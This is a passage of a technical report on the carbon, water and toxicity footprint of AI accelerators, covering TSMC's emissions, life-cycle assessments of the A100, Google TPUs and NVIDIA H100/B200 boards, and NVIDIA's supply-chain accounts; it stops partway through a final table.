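Per unit of computing, the side-by-side design is about 20% worse than the original, and the stacked design is 6% better. The side-by-side GPU finishes training tasks 7 to 14% sooner because it can move data to and from memory faster, but this does not make up for its 28% higher emissions.

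The 99% assumption changes the size of the gap but not the ranking. At 99.9% per attachment, almost 98% of the side-by-side packages would work and most of the assembly penalty would disappear. Even if no package failed, the side-by-side design would cause about 18% more emissions than the stacked one. Manufacturers do not publish their success rates. Watson and colleagues' model leaves out cracking and warping, which become more likely as memory makers thin the dies for taller stacks, so the stacked design may perform worse in a real factory than in the model.

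Assembly losses will matter more as packages grow. The market research firm TechInsights, in *The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025), expects the average accelerator to contain about 250 high-bandwidth memory dies by 2030, six times as many as when it made the forecast. This commercial forecast is hard to check, but its direction matches the growth in memory per GPU since the A100. The flat 0.15 kilograms that Gupta and colleagues add for packaging a chip is suitable for a phone processor but far too low for a package with this much memory. Newer design tools, such as the one in *CarbonPATH* (Choppali Sudarshan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), include a separate term for advanced packaging.

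### How uncertain the estimates are

In *CarbonClarity*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the single values in the formula with probability distributions. They based yield on TSMC's published defect densities, electricity on three years of data from the grids where chip factories operate, and gases on the error margins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reach 300% for sulphur hexafluoride. For energy per area, they adjusted imec's figures for the efficiency that factories gain with experience. TSMC's 28-nanometre process, for example, became 2.6 times as energy-efficient in its first three years of mass production.

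| Process | Average, kg CO2e per cm² | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 1.18 | 0.38 | 1.92 |
| 7 nanometres | 2.52 | 0.99 | 4.13 |

For the 7-nanometre process, the 95th percentile is 1.6 times the average. Energy per area contributes the most uncertainty and process gases the least. For large dies, yield adds a long tail of high values. In one example, the 95th percentile is 51 kilograms for a server processor made as a single 777-square-millimetre die and 29 kilograms for the same processor made of four dies.

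The true uncertainty is probably larger. Chen and colleagues did not vary the materials term, the largest one for a factory with clean electricity. The newest process they cover is 7 nanometres, while current accelerators use newer processes with less public data. Published estimates also vary more than the distributions suggest. Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin point to a sevenfold spread in earlier estimates, which they attribute to differences in scope, data and methods.

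### What the factories report

TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's processors, publishes the most useful figures for comparison. According to its *2025 Sustainability Report*, renewable sources supplied 5.78 billion kilowatt-hours, or 20.1% of its electricity, so the company used almost 29 billion kilowatt-hours in total. The emissions in the table below are combined totals for TSMC and its subsidiaries, from *Climate-related Information of Listed Companies*. The other 2024 figures come from TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power*.

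| TSMC | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions, million tonnes CO2e | 1.82 | 2.20 |
| Emissions from purchased electricity, million tonnes CO2e | 10.96 | 11.13 |
| Renewable share of electricity | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| Emissions per unit of production, compared with 2020 | +19% | +2% |

The model can be tested by comparing its ratio of direct to electricity emissions with that of real factories. In imec's virtual factory, the ratio is 1 to 8 with gas treatment and about 1 to 1.6 without. At TSMC's parent company, which runs most of the Taiwanese factories, it was about 1 to 6 in 2025, much closer to the treated case. The test is not fully independent, because TSMC calculates its direct emissions with IPCC guidelines and imec also relies on IPCC assumptions for gas treatment.

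Estimates of supply-chain emissions agree far less well. TSMC reports 36.3 million tonnes from its suppliers and other outside activities, 2.7 times its direct and electricity emissions combined. For imec's treated wafer, materials and waste add only about a quarter to direct and electricity emissions. Much of the gap arises because TSMC also counts new machines, outsourced packaging and fuel production, and a company building many factories buys a lot of equipment in a single year. Still, the gap shows how much may be missing from the formula, which excludes factories and machines.

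Gas treatment works well where factories install it. TSMC reports that it destroys or captures 96% of its fluorinated gases, and the tool by Lee and colleagues lets users choose a treatment rate of 95%, 97% or 99%. Samsung (2026) reports 55 large catalytic treatment systems in its chip division, three of them new in 2025. Yet TSMC's direct emissions rose by 21% in one year, partly because new factories entered the inventory. If the treatment rate stays at 96%, the remaining 4% grows in proportion to production.

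Carbon tetrafluoride is the hardest of these gases to destroy, so an alternative is to use less of it. imec tested an etching method that sends the gas in short pulses, and cut the use of carbon tetrafluoride in one step by 98%. But the step took longer, so it used more electricity and its overall impact rose. Combining the pulses with ordinary etching for the thickest layer brought the overall impact below that of the original process.

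### Water, persistent chemicals and local conflicts

TSMC withdrew 105 billion litres of water in 2022 and discharged 71 billion litres of wastewater, according to figures that Schön and colleagues collected. Estimates for the world's chip factories range from under 200 billion litres a year, scaled up from TSMC, to 450 billion, scaled up from European factories. Factories in dry or crowded regions recycle more, so neither TSMC nor the European factories are typical of the whole industry.

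Song (2026) reports in *SK hynix Saves 170,000 Metric Tons of Water Per Day* that SK hynix, a leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, saved that amount each day in 2025 by using less water and recycling it. The savings equal the daily consumption of four or five very large factories. The company's water reuse has grown by 54% in four years, and its Cheongju plant also uses sewage from outside the site. Water savings do not measure how much a company still withdraws, and they can grow simply because the company produces more chips.

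The wastewater contains hydrofluoric acid and other chemicals that the factory has to treat. The most persistent are per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which barely break down in nature and can accumulate in living things. imec finds them in photoresists, cooling liquids, some etching gases and Teflon machine seals. Schön and colleagues report that most unused PFAS stay in the wastewater. The emissions formula does not include PFAS, and imec mentions them only as a possible future addition to its comparisons. A factory could therefore cut its carbon footprint without reducing PFAS pollution.

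Site audits provide little information about such pollution. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025) on a TSMC packaging plant in Longtan, Taiwan, describes a three-day audit that found no breaches of the alliance's standard and recommended Platinum certification. The result is evidence of good water management at one plant, which does not carry out the full sequence of wafer processing.

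Conflicts over factories usually concern shared resources. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating part of the island's farmland while the chip factories kept running. In Kaohsiung, the city approved TSMC factories on land that oil refineries had polluted, after an environmental assessment that Reccessary's *Is TSMC an effective environmental steward for Taiwan?* calls "perfunctory". The same article puts the electricity use of three factories there at 5.5 billion kilowatt-hours, or 18% of the city's consumption. This is probably an estimate for full operation, since TSMC added the first two phases of its Kaohsiung plant to its emissions inventory only in 2025. The article criticizes the planning and the load on the grid, but does not document new pollution from the chip factories.

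### Rising totals and the chipmakers' answer

TSMC's emissions per unit of production were 2% higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the table of targets in its report, although the report's text describes this as a rise in total emissions. Direct and electricity emissions have grown by about 45% in five years, since the company says that a 31% cut would bring them back to the 2020 level. The unit of production is one patterned layer on one wafer. Newer chips need more layers, so emissions per wafer can rise while emissions per unit fall.

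Eco-Business, in *TSMC's renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan's AI chip advantage at risk* (2026), asks whether TSMC can have a credible climate plan when its electricity demand is growing so fast. Only 11.4% of the electricity used in its Taiwanese factories in 2025 was renewable. The company reports no electricity emissions for its plants in China, the United States and Japan, because it counts all their power as renewable.

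In response, TSMC points to its efficiency record and its plans for renewable power. It carried out 2,141 energy-saving measures in 2025, saving about 900 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 3% of its consumption. Its 3-nanometre process used energy 50% more efficiently in its second year of volume production. TSMC plans to raise its renewable share to 35% in 2026, 60% in 2030 and 100% in 2040, and now promises the 31% cut by 2030. In *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway*, Chao (2026) welcomes this for the Taiwan Climate Action Network as the first absolute target for 2030, but still criticises the company's progress on renewable energy.

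Whether efficiency and renewable power are enough depends on growth. If TSMC reached 60% renewable electricity in 2030 while its direct emissions and the carbon intensity of its remaining power stayed the same, it could increase its electricity use by only about a quarter over five years and still meet the target. With faster growth, meeting the target would require a cleaner Taiwanese grid, a higher renewable share or lower emissions from process gases.

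## Life-cycle assessments of accelerators compared

Five groups have published life-cycle assessments of accelerators. Falk and colleagues assessed the A100 card they had taken apart, and Lees-Perasso and colleagues extended the work to seven more NVIDIA cards. Google's *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers five generations of the company's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the servers that hold them. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* and its counterpart for the newer B200 each cover a baseboard with eight accelerators. Morand and colleagues turned earlier results into a formula and applied it to 174 cards.

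| Object | Boundary | Chip-factory data | Impacts covered | kg CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 card | mining to disposal | commercial database | 16 | 128 at the factory gate |
| Eight NVIDIA cards | mining to disposal, use only for the A100 | same database | 16 | 60 to 150 per card, without use |
| Five TPUs with hosts | mining to disposal, plus the data centre building | Google's suppliers and imec's model | CO2e only | 386 to 1,101 per TPU, without use |
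| Two NVIDIA baseboards | mining to factory gate | NVIDIA's suppliers and imec's model | CO2e only | 1,312 and 2,274 per board |
| 174 NVIDIA cards | mining to factory gate | values from other studies | CO2e and metals | about 50 to 200 per card |

The two companies have the best access to factories but report only carbon emissions. The independent researchers cover more environmental impacts but rely on databases for all their data on chip manufacturing.

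### Sixteen impacts of one A100

Falk and colleagues put the A100 at 127.6 kilograms of CO2e when it leaves the factory. The processor and its memory account for 82% of this, the circuit board and the power modules for about 6% each, and the heatsink for 4%. Air freight adds 13 kilograms and disposal 2. For the use phase they assume three years of non-stop training at 400 watts, the card's rated power, which takes 10,512 kilowatt-hours. With French electricity at 90 grams per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 946 kilograms, or 87% of the life-cycle total. (The paper's abstract gives 96% for training BLOOM in France, which does not fit its own totals of 38.9 tonnes for use and 5.8 for hardware.)

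Lees-Perasso and colleagues assessed the same card using the French electricity mix of 2021, which works out to about 108 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and estimated use-phase emissions of 1,140 kilograms. They also compared each impact with planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much pressure the Earth's natural systems can withstand. Dividing a boundary by the world's population gives a yearly budget per person, which for climate is 845 kilograms of CO2e. The last column of the table shows the share of one person's budget that the card uses in each year of service. The table omits delivery because it never exceeds 1% in these rows.

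| Impact | Making | Use | Disposal | Share of one person's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels and uranium | 1% | 98% | under 0.1% | 146% |
| Fine particles | 4% | 96% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Climate change | 10% | 89% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Toxicity to freshwater life | 35% | 31% | 33% | 12% |
| Minerals and metals | 85% | 15% | under 0.1% | 9% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | 99.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 2.4% |
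| Ozone depletion | 83% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

Falk and colleagues find that the use phase causes the largest share of impact in 11 of the 16 categories. Manufacturing leads in the other five: both kinds of human toxicity, metal depletion, ozone depletion and freshwater toxicity. Freshwater toxicity is close to a three-way tie, and Lees-Perasso and colleagues do not list it among the categories where manufacturing leads.

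The categories dominated by manufacturing are also those in which the card uses little of the budget. This weakens the claim that carbon figures leave out the worst damage but does not refute it. Lees-Perasso and colleagues warn against using budgets to rank impacts because scientists do not agree on a sound way to do so. The European Commission gives its toxicity models its lowest class of recommendation. The cancer figure is an estimate of extra cases across the world population, and Falk and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether those cases occur among a few people living near a smelter or are spread thinly over millions.

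Lees-Perasso and colleagues also model the same card answering users' requests instead of training, using measurements from a BLOOM service in which each card drew about 125 watts. Emissions from use then fall to 355 kilograms of CO2e, and the share from making the card rises from 10% to 25% of the total. Making the card also becomes the largest cause of water use, at 51%, although the study has no usable water data for disposal. The results have not had the outside critical review that ISO standards require for published comparisons between products, but the study documents its assumptions in detail.

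### The heatsink, the gold and the measured data

The heatsink accounts for 80% of the metal depletion from making an A100. Its depletion score is 0.0051 kilograms of antimony equivalent, about 30 times that of the processor and memory combined. Falk and colleagues attribute the heatsink's high score to its copper.

Copper accounts for less than half of the score of 0.0051 kilograms. The European method uses the older depletion factors, in which a kilogram of gold counts as much as 37 tonnes of copper. Multiplying those factors by the laboratory's composition data for the heatsink gives 0.0018 kilograms for 1.3 kilograms of copper, 0.0016 for 30 milligrams of gold (a doubtful reading) and 0.0005 for silver. Losses in manufacturing probably account for most of the rest.

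The 30 milligrams of gold may also explain why switching to measured composition raised metal depletion by 33% but the carbon footprint by only 1.8%. The 33% rise is about 0.0015 kilograms of antimony equivalent, almost exactly what the gold contributes. The match may be a coincidence, because the measurements changed many other entries too. A second laboratory could test this cheaply by analysing another A100 heatsink.

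The choice of database affects the carbon footprint far more than the measured composition does. When Falk and colleagues recalculated the processor and memory with imec's data, the result differed by around 50%, though they do not say in which direction. A change of that size would move the card's total from 128 kilograms to about 75 or about 180. The teardown therefore measures the materials well but leaves the largest part of the carbon footprint uncertain.

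The French study has less evidence for the other seven cards. The researchers identified the parts of five of them by eye and filled in the rest from public specifications. ADEME gives a range of 60 to 150 kilograms for all eight. Differences in die size and memory explain much of this range. The small L4 comes to 57.5 kilograms at the factory gate, compared with 126 for the A100.

### Google's TPUs and the server around them

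Schneider and colleagues assess a complete AI computer, with four or eight TPUs and the host that controls them, and divide the result by the number of TPUs. They leave out racks and network equipment but include a share of the data centre building. Their manufacturing data combine imec's model with Google's own figures for die sizes, yields and gas treatment, most of which the company keeps secret. For the use phase, they measured the power TPUs drew across Google's data centres and assumed a life of six years.

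| TPU (first year of deployment) | Accelerator | Host | Building | Total embodied, kg CO2e | Embodied, g per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 208 | 119 | 59 | 386 | 114 |
| v4 (2020) | 366 | 210 | 117 | 693 | 79 |
| v5e (2023) | 238 | 106 | 59 | 402 | 103 |
| v5p (2023) | 585 | 299 | 218 | 1,101 | 58 |
| v6e (2024) | 323 | 260 | 109 | 692 | 38 |

An assessment of the accelerator card alone leaves out the host, which causes between 31% and 45% of the emissions from making and transporting the hardware. The host's share is highest in the v6e, because Google tripled the host's main memory to 1,536 gigabytes to support the training of language models.

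The last column uses Google's compute carbon intensity, measured in grams of CO2e per exaflop. Counters in the chips record the operations that TPUs actually perform, so idle time and inefficient software raise the figure. With emissions from electricity included, the intensity fell by about two thirds in four years, from 460 grams for the v4i to 156 for the v6e.

The published figures also imply that Google expects the five TPU generations to run at an average of 10 to 22% of their peak speed over six years. Dividing a TPU's embodied emissions by its embodied intensity gives the number of operations expected over that period, and dividing that by six years gives the average speed.

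A fall in emissions per operation can overstate the fall in emissions per task. To test emissions per operation as a measure, Schneider and colleagues ran two training jobs on the v5e and the v6e. In the first, emissions per operation were 41% lower on the v6e and emissions per training step were 39% lower. In the second, they were 43% and 27% lower. This implies that the v6e performed about 29% more operations per step than the v5e in the second job. Schneider and colleagues left the cause to future work.

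*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) updates Google's measure for Ironwood, the company's seventh-generation TPU. Ironwood emits 3.7 times less CO2e per operation than the v5p, mainly because it performs five times as many operations in the same time, while its energy use and manufacturing emissions rose by smaller factors. Combining the published shares gives roughly 17 grams of embodied CO2e per exaflop and 74 grams in total.

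Older TPUs also improved without hardware changes. The v5e's intensity fell by 43% in 15 months, from 398 to 228 grams, which Huang and Patterson attribute to a 72% rise in average utilisation. Part of the fall may come from electricity purchases, because the newer figures use emissions per kilowatt-hour from 2024 and the older ones from 2023. Even so, keeping existing chips busier brought a gain comparable to that from some new generations, since moving from the v4 to the v5p improved the intensity by only 17%.

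### How a larger footprint became a 24% reduction

The footprint of NVIDIA's B200 baseboard is 73% higher than that of the H100 baseboard. Memory accounts for most of the increase, rising from 546 to 1,123 kilograms, while processors and other chips rose from 332 to 643 kilograms and cooling parts from 230 to 267. Memory capacity grew faster than memory emissions, so the footprint per gigabyte fell from 0.85 to 0.78 kilograms.

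The 24% reduction that NVIDIA reports, from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per exaflop, comes from dividing each footprint by the number of sixteen-bit operations the board could perform over its life. The company does not state the lifetime, but its other figures reveal it:

- H100: 1,312 kilograms / 0.66 grams per exaflop = 2.0 million exaflops. At 16 petaflops (0.016 exaflops) a second, this takes 124 million seconds, or 3.9 years.
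- B200: 2,274 kilograms / 0.50 grams per exaflop = 4.5 million exaflops. At 36 petaflops a second, this takes 126 million seconds, or 4.0 years.

NVIDIA therefore assumes four years of nonstop operation at the datasheet's top speed. That speed includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, a technique called sparsity. Without them, the peak is half as high. At 35% of this lower peak, the efficiency reported for training GPT-4, the two boards would come to 3.8 and 2.9 grams per exaflop. The reduction would still be 24%, provided that both boards reach the same share of their peak and last equally long.

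The reduction also depends on the type of arithmetic. For the 64-bit calculations common in scientific simulation, NVIDIA lists 270 trillion operations a second for the H100 board and 296 trillion for the B200. By that measure, the footprint per operation is 58% higher for the B200. Sixteen-bit arithmetic is a fair basis for a board sold mainly for AI, but a laboratory that simulates the weather might find the 64-bit comparison more relevant.

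NVIDIA's *Corporate Sustainability* page presents the result as a 24% reduction in embodied emissions "across large AI workloads" but omits that emissions per board rose. The claim therefore holds only for a fixed amount of computing.

These figures cannot be compared with Google's. Google's embodied intensity for the v5p is 58 grams per exaflop, 88 times NVIDIA's figure for the H100, but very little of that gap reflects a difference between the two chips. Google's embodied total per accelerator is 6.7 times as high, partly because it includes the host and the building. Google also divides that total by one-thirteenth as many operations, because it counts the operations its chips actually perform, while NVIDIA counts the maximum its chips could perform.

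### One formula for 174 cards

Few cards have an assessment of their own, so Morand and colleagues estimate the rest from specifications:

footprint = die area × 1.97 kg per cm² + memory in GB × 1.84 kg per GB + 33.4 kg

The last term is the fixed impact of the casing, heatsink, circuit board and transport of components. The memory term comes from dividing 3.45 kilograms per square centimetre of memory die by an assumed density of 1.88 gigabytes per square centimetre. The factor for the processor die comes from data on Intel processors made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017 with an older 14-nanometre process.

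For the A100, the formula gives 123 kilograms, close to the 126 of the French study. This match is limited support for the formula, which takes its fixed term and its memory factor from that same study. The match also results from errors that cancel out. The fixed term is higher than the sum of its four parts in the French component table, which is 14 kilograms, or 22 with the power modules, and Morand and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their result for the processor and memory is 90 kilograms, 15 less than the French one. For the L4, the formula gives 83 kilograms, 45% more than the French estimate of 57.5.

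The H100 is a better test because NVIDIA's figure is more independent. Morand and colleagues report 225 kilograms per card, compared with 164 for one eighth of NVIDIA's baseboard. Multiplying the die area of 8.14 square centimetres by 1.97 kilograms per square centimetre reproduces their die figure of 16 kilograms. Their memory figure of 176 kilograms corresponds to 96 gigabytes, but each H100 on this baseboard has 80. Correcting the capacity lowers memory to 147 kilograms and the card to 197.

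| Part of one H100, kg CO2e | Published formula result | Recalculated for 80 GB | NVIDIA's baseboard / 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 176 | 147.1 | 68.3 |
| Processor and other chips | 16 | 16.0 | 41.5 |
| Everything else | 33.4 | 33.4 | 54.2 |
| Total | 225 | 196.5 | 164.0 |

The correction removes 29 kilograms of the 61-kilogram difference between the two estimates. The remaining 32 kilograms are a net figure, because the formula's memory figure is 79 kilograms higher than NVIDIA's and its other two figures are 25 and 21 kilograms lower.

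The gap for the processor probably arises because the formula uses an old manufacturing process and NVIDIA's category also includes the switch chips on the baseboard. With imec's data for a recent process, the yield calculation for a die of this size gives about 35 kilograms, much closer to NVIDIA's 41.5 than to 16. Part of the gap in "everything else" comes from assembly, which NVIDIA counts at about 14 kilograms per accelerator.

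The memory gap remains unexplained. The formula would match NVIDIA's 68 kilograms if memory density were 4 gigabytes per square centimetre, more than twice the value used, or if emissions per square centimetre were less than half the value used. Both differences may contribute, since Morand and colleagues used an average density for memory from 2015 to 2021. NVIDIA publishes neither the area of its memory dies nor the emissions factor it applied to them, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is more accurate.

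This uncertainty affects the study's main finding, a rise from about 50 kilograms per card in 2013 to about 200 for recent models. The formula gives an increase of 122 kilograms from the P100 of 2016 to the H100, and memory accounts for 118 of these. If memory makers had doubled the capacity per square centimetre between the two cards, the increase would shrink to 48 kilograms. Morand and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed density is unrealistic. The direction of the trend is more certain than its size, because footprints per accelerator also rise for NVIDIA's two baseboards and Google's TPUs. The study's worldwide total is uncertain for the same reason, since it multiplies these footprints by sales.

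### What moves the balance between making and use

Embodied impact is fixed, while emissions from use grow with power, hours and the carbon intensity of the grid, so manufacturing's share of the total can take almost any value. The table varies one assumption at a time for the A100, with 141 kilograms of emissions for manufacturing, delivery and disposal. "Half idle" means the card works half the time and draws 85 watts the rest of the time.

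| Case | Grid, g CO2e per kWh | Emissions from use, kg | Embodied share | Total per hour of work, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 3 years, France | 90 | 946 | 13% | 41.4 |
| Same, 1 year | 90 | 315 | 31% | 52.1 |
| Same, 6 years | 90 | 1,892 | 7% | 38.7 |
| Same, 3 years, half idle | 90 | 574 | 20% | 54.4 |
| Same, 3 years, Iowa | about 410 | 4,310 | 3% | 169.4 |
| Same, 3 years, very clean grid | 31 | 326 | 30% | 17.8 |
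| Answering requests at 125 watts, 3 years, France | 90 | 296 | 32% | 16.6 |

A card can have a high embodied share and a low total footprint. Moving it from Iowa to a very clean grid raises the embodied share from 3% to 30% while cutting total emissions per hour by almost 90%. Idle time raises both the embodied share and the emissions per hour of work. Extending the card's life from three years to six saves only 2.7 grams per hour in both France and Iowa, and in Iowa that is a barely noticeable part of the total. These comparisons assume the same card throughout and do not account for any gains from a newer one.

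Lifetime matters much more for impacts that come mainly from manufacturing. Falk and colleagues found that using a card for one year instead of three almost triples its cancer toxicity per hour of work, while using it for four years reduces the toxicity to about three quarters of the three-year figure. Changing the card's power between 300 and 500 watts moves the climate result by about a quarter in either direction and hardly affects metals. How long to keep a card can therefore be a minor decision for carbon but the main one for toxicity and metal depletion.

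Utilisation is also one of the least certain inputs. Falk and colleagues assume that training clusters keep their cards allocated all the time, which they describe as the maximum case. The French report gives 65% for training in its chapter on scope but uses 100% in its calculations. At 65%, the embodied impact per hour of work would rise from 5.4 to 8.3 grams.

### Location-based and contract-based electricity

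The reported balance also depends on how companies count electricity. Location-based accounting multiplies a data centre's consumption by the average emissions rate of the local grid. Contract-based accounting, which the Greenhouse Gas Protocol calls market-based, gives the company credit for clean electricity it has bought. The purchases only have to match consumption over a year and within a broad market. The United States and Canada count as one market, so a wind farm can offset the consumption of a data centre it could not supply.

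Google also calculates a stricter version that counts clean electricity only if a plant produces it on the same grid and in the same hour as Google uses it. Schneider and colleagues cite research showing that buying clean electricity this way reduces grid emissions more effectively than yearly matching. The next table applies the methods to one v6e, whose embodied footprint is 692 kilograms in every row.

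| Method, with Google's 2023 average unless noted | g CO2e per kWh | Emissions from use over 6 years, kg | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 5,759 | 11% |
| Clean electricity matched by hour and grid | 212 | 3,305 | 17% |
| Contract-based | 135 | 2,141 | 24% |
| Hypothetical: 90% clean on every grid, every hour | 31 | 509 | 58% |

The chip draws the same amount of power in the first three rows. Manufacturing makes up a larger share of the footprint when a method gives more credit for clean electricity purchases, so a company that relies on contract-based figures will see suppliers as a larger part of its problem. Ironwood's embodied share is 23% when contracts are counted and 8% when they are not. Location-based figures are better for comparing the efficiency of two chips because they do not depend on how much wind power each company bought. The hourly figures come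 closest to describing what the purchases achieve.

Schneider and colleagues estimate that using 90% clean power at manufacturing sites would also cut the emissions from making a TPU by 47%, if half of those emissions come from electricity. Manufacturing and use would then each cause about half of a much smaller total. Most of this manufacturing depends on Asian grids, which are far from 90% clean.

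Google's corporate accounts for 2023 attribute 32% of its emissions to hardware manufacturing, compared with about 25% for TPUs in the life-cycle assessment. Both figures can be right because corporate accounts count a machine's whole manufacturing footprint in the year of purchase, while the assessment spreads it over six years. The corporate accounts also cover consumer devices and other products unrelated to AI.

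### Agreement on semiconductors, disagreement on amounts

In all five assessments, semiconductors are the main source of carbon emissions from making accelerators. Falk and colleagues estimate that memory, processors and power modules cause 89% of the A100's footprint. Memory and other chips cause 67% of the H100 baseboard's footprint and 78% of the B200's. In Google's figures, the footprint grew between TPU generations mainly because of larger dies, more high-bandwidth memory and more main memory in the host.

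The studies differ on how this carbon divides between memory and logic. In NVIDIA's figures, memory accounts for about 1.7 times as much as all other chips on the baseboard. In Morand and colleagues' formula, after the correction to 80 gigabytes, it accounts for nine times as much as the processor. Schneider and colleagues put memory at about 38% of manufacturing emissions, but that includes the host's main memory. The French studies combine the processor and its memory into one item. imec's model of a GPU made of small dies gives a memory-to-logic ratio of 1.9, which supports NVIDIA's figure, although NVIDIA took some of its factory data from imec.

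Estimates for cooling parts also differ. Falk and colleagues attribute 4.8 kilograms of CO2e to the A100's heatsink, or about 3.6 per kilogram of metal. NVIDIA attributes 230 kilograms to the cooling parts of the H100 baseboard. At the A100's rate, this would require 64 kilograms of metal, but the whole baseboard weighs 24 kilograms. NVIDIA collected data from its suppliers of cooling parts, so most likely either shaping and joining the metal takes far more energy than the database figures reflect, or the H100's heatsinks contain more aluminium, which takes much more energy to produce than copper.

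The largest disagreement is over the footprint of the accelerator itself.

| Accelerator | Memory, GB | Making, kg CO2e per accelerator | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 40 | 128 | independent researchers |
| TPU v4 | 32 | 366 | Google |
| H100 | 80 | 164 | NVIDIA |
| TPU v5p | 96 | 585 | Google |
| B200 | 180 | 284 | NVIDIA |

The TPU v4 has less memory than the A100 and a die at least a quarter smaller, yet its footprint is almost three times the A100's. The TPU figures exclude the host and the building but include transport, though even air freight adds only 13 kilograms to an A100. Google's trays may contain heavier boards and cooling equipment, and its yields and factory data may be less favourable than those in public databases. The published documents do not show how much each of these factors contributes.

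Falk and colleagues think their result confirms the 150 kilograms per card that earlier studies of BLOOM assumed. The agreement is weak support, because Schneider and colleagues trace the 150-kilogram figure to a source that described it as "arbitrary". If making an A100 emitted as much as making a TPU v4, the embodied share in the French training case would rise from 13% to about 28%, roughly as much as if the card lasted a little over one year instead of three.

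## Company reports and sales figures: the size of the total

Two ways of estimating the total emissions from making AI hardware give results for NVIDIA that differ almost ninefold. Morand and colleagues multiplied the number of AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 by a footprint per card, which gave 0.7 million tonnes of CO2e. NVIDIA reported 6.0 million tonnes from the goods and services it bought in the fiscal year to January 2025.

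### Cards sold times footprint per card

NVIDIA does not publish quarterly unit sales. The best public substitute is *AI Chip Sales*, a database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by its estimated average price. If the estimated price is too high, the count will be too low.

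One good check on Epoch's model is a statement by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

The Epoch AI figures add up to 3.09 million cards for the four quarters studied by Morand and colleagues. Their total of 698,000 tonnes is therefore 226 kilograms per card, almost the same as their formula gives for the H100. Using NVIDIA's figure of 164 kilograms would lower the total to 507,000 tonnes, but that is probably too low because many of the cards were H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory instead of the H100's 80. The published range of 430,000 to 1,074,000 tonnes accounts for uncertain sales and differences between versions of a card, but not for the disputed footprint of memory.

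Morand and colleagues also estimate metal depletion at 18.7 tonnes of antimony equivalent. Their method gives every card nearly the same value, so this total provides little information beyond the number of cards.

### NVIDIA's accounts and Greenpeace's reading

Companies report emissions from their own sites as scope 1, from the energy they buy as scope 2, and from suppliers and customers as scope 3. The table shows the figures in NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 report, in thousands of tonnes of CO2e. NVIDIA's fiscal years end in late January.

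| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased goods and services | 3,216 | 6,036 | 9,302 |
| Capital goods | 200 | 570 | 955 |
| Other upstream sources | 222 | 306 | 444 |
| Scope 3 total | 3,638 | 6,913 | 10,701 |
| Scopes 1 and 2, counting clean-power purchases | 49 | 9 | 10 |
| Scopes 1 and 2, at local grid averages | 187 | 237 | 319 |

NVIDIA's scope 3 total leaves out the electricity customers use to run its products. In Trellis' *NVIDIA's top ESG priority*, Josh Parker, NVIDIA's head of sustainability, says running the company's products is "by far" its biggest impact.

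Greenpeace East Asia points out that NVIDIA's scope 3 emissions nearly tripled in two years, to almost the annual emissions of Lebanon. It argues that NVIDIA is shifting the burden to Taiwan and South Korea, where its main suppliers operate. By Greenpeace's analysis, NVIDIA's 20 largest East Asian manufacturing suppliers get only 24% of their electricity from renewable sources. The group wants NVIDIA to extend its goal of 100% renewable electricity to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030, and to invest in renewable power there.

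NVIDIA emphasises efficiency. Its targets are to halve scope 1 and 2 emissions by fiscal 2030 and to cut emissions from the use of its GPUs by 75% per unit of computing speed. According to a Trellis article, NVIDIA has made no specific pledge to reduce total supply-chain emissions. It asks suppliers to set climate targets, and 80% had done so when the article was published.

Greenpeace's arithmetic is correct, but its figure of over 99% for scope 3's share of NVIDIA's emissions depends on counting clean-power purchases. At local grid averages, the share is 97%. The claim that NVIDIA is shifting emissions is weaker, because the company has no chip factories and the increase comes from more production. NVIDIA's reported energy use per dollar implies that revenue grew about 3.5-fold over the two years, so emissions from purchased goods fell from about 53 to 43 grams per dollar of revenue, though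 total emissions still rose.

NVIDIA used to estimate emissions by multiplying its spending in each industry by that industry's average emissions per dollar. For fiscal 2026 it switched to suppliers' own data for key components. The fiscal 2025 figure still matches the roughly 6 million tonnes that Trellis quoted from the previous report, so NVIDIA apparently did not recalculate it with the new method. The 54% rise in the latest year therefore reflects both growth and the change of method.

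### What explains the gap

A count of accelerator cards leaves out much of the hardware around them. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers the French supercomputer Jean Zay, whose servers each hold four H100s. The four GPUs account for 656 kilograms per server, and the host adds 1,400 kilograms, or 350 per GPU. *Green500* (2026) gives 387 tonnes for an entire cluster of 80 H100 servers, including network, storage and spare parts. Its hourly figures imply 320 GPUs, or 1.2 tonnes per GPU, seven times NVIDIA's figure for the card.

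Only part of this equipment appears in NVIDIA's accounts, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers. Epoch cites an estimate that complete servers made up about 20% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2023. The table's lower limit for the host equipment uses this share, and its upper limit assumes that NVIDIA bought the host for every card. The figures for networking and other products are based on the crude assumption that emissions are proportional to revenue.

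| Step from the card count to NVIDIA's accounts | Million tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|
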